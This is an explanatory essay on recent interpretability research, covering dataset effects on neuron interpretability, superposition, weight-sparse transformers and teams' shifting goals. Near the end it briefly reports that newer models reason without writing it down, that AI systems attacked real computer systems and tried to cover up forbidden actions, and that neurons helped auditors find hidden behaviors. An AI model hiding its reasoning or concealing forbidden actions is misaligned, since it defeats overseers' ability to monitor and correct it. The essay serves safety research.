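A neuron that seems easy to interpret on ordinary web pages may be harder to interpret on other texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and argues that this choice is crucial. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has tested, so an explanation has to work on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones.

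The post suggests trying several kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasize in training
- attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules

It reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether neurons would look less monosemantic on these texts. But the concern is reasonable, because the "Schönhe" neuron looked so monosemantic on its strongest activations.

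### Clean neurons do not rule out superposition

Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to explain mixed neurons by superposition. Even if that is right, language models can still contain superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, but its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron had one job and its own output direction, those directions could not all be orthogonal. The information passing between layers would then be in superposition even though each neuron was interpretable.

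Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, like the pair that stores a sum and a difference. And a network can store information in a nonlinear code, in which no single direction represents a feature.

Sometimes a neuron seems polysemantic only because the researcher doesn't know the concept it tracks. For example, a neuron that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix may just track entropy, but these triggers would look unrelated to someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

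### Do the unexplained neurons share a linear correction?

Cammarata's estimate leaves 2–4% of poles unexplained, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. In the feature decoder, neurons that seemed just as unreadable turned out to work together to compute an approximate copy of the input. None of the 2026 studies tests whether unexplained neurons in a language model do something similar.

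The closest candidates are 17 neurons that Shilov and colleagues call "always on". Each was among the five most influential neurons in its layer for more than 20% of texts. But the researchers kept these neurons in place whenever they tested whether a group of neurons was sufficient, so the experiments don't show what the always-on neurons do.

Polysemantic neurons in large language models are unlikely to form the same kind of group as in the decoder, where 65 neurons copied 64 numbers. Copying a residual stream of 4,096 numbers that way would take thousands of neurons in one layer. The copy would also be of little use, because a transformer, unlike the decoder, has residual connections that already carry the stream past the neurons unchanged.

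A shared correction could still be useful for strengthening some directions in the residual stream and weakening others. If it were spread over thousands of weakly active neurons, Shilov and colleagues would not have found it, because they recorded only five neurons per layer for each text. Tigges and colleagues would have removed most of it when they set the weak activations to zero, and it could account for part of the 2.9% rise in loss. This is speculation, but one could test it:

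1. Collect the neurons in one layer that are active on most texts and have no good description.
2. Calculate their effective linear map from the weights into and out of the group.
3. Compare the map with those of random groups of the same size.
4. Ablate the neurons one at a time and then all together.

The second step is harder than in the decoder because a gated neuron, unlike an active ReLU neuron, is not linear. It multiplies two sums that both depend on the input, so it is approximately linear only if one of them stays nearly constant.

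### Training networks to be readable

One can train models with far fewer connections instead of looking for readable parts in ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

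Leaving out random connections did not work for the feature decoders. In preliminary tests, Jermyn and colleagues got much better results by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and adding new connections elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also let training determine which connections are kept.

These transformers fall between toy models and ordinary language models. They have many layers and learn from real data whose features nobody knows, but each neuron has few connections.

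Gao and colleagues tested their sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. It works as follows:

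1. One neuron in the first layer becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model makes this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the mechanism.

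The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Polysemantic neurons remain even in these models, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations, similar to those for the decoders: a small amount of superposition may be useful in itself, or the models may still have too few neurons. They have not tested which is right.

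### Reading single weights

If sparse models are easier to interpret, their individual weights should be too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by having a language model write a short rule for when a weight matters. For example, one weight matters near words such as "called" and "shouted".

They tested each rule by setting the weight to zero everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applies. To pass, this must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead must undo at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule such as "always" would pass.

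| Model | Weights with a good rule, same text | Weights with a reliable rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages include only nonzero weights. In the dense models, nearly all the rules that worked on the original text failed the stricter test on new text. This supports the concern about datasets, since a rule can describe the sample instead of the weight. The sparse models did much better, although most of their weights had no reliable rule either. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule.

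Neurons in sparse models also seem fairly interpretable. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tested descriptions of 14 neurons in one sparse transformer, and 12 of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations better than chance.

The low figures for dense models are consistent with the claim that their neurons are mostly readable. Thousands of weights feed into each neuron, so a neuron can have a clear function even if no single weight does. But recovering an algorithm requires understanding the connections as well as the neurons, and the connections in dense models remain hard to read.

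### Should full reverse-engineering remain the goal?

Cammarata thinks researchers can now make rapid progress by studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running many of the experiments. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the hope that larger dense models use similar circuits. But they think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

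The main disagreement is whether descriptions of a network's parts will together explain the whole network. Even in the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number, descriptions of five readable neurons were not enough to estimate how often the network is right. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and small errors in their descriptions could accumulate in the same way.

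Two large research teams no longer treat full reverse-engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now works directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and picks those where its skills give it an advantage.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

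One of Lindsey's reasons is that safety work urgently needs interpretability. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.

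These reasons do not depend on whether neurons are readable, and readable neurons can be useful without a full explanation of the model. Anthropic had published Shone and Dunlap's results only ten days earlier. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models.

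The case for full explanations is strongest for behavior that nobody has seen yet, since a detector built from known examples may miss it. As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only a narrow but important part of a model's behavior, such as deception. They would train a sparse model alongside the dense one on texts that involve that behavior, with added layers that translate between the two models' activations. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.
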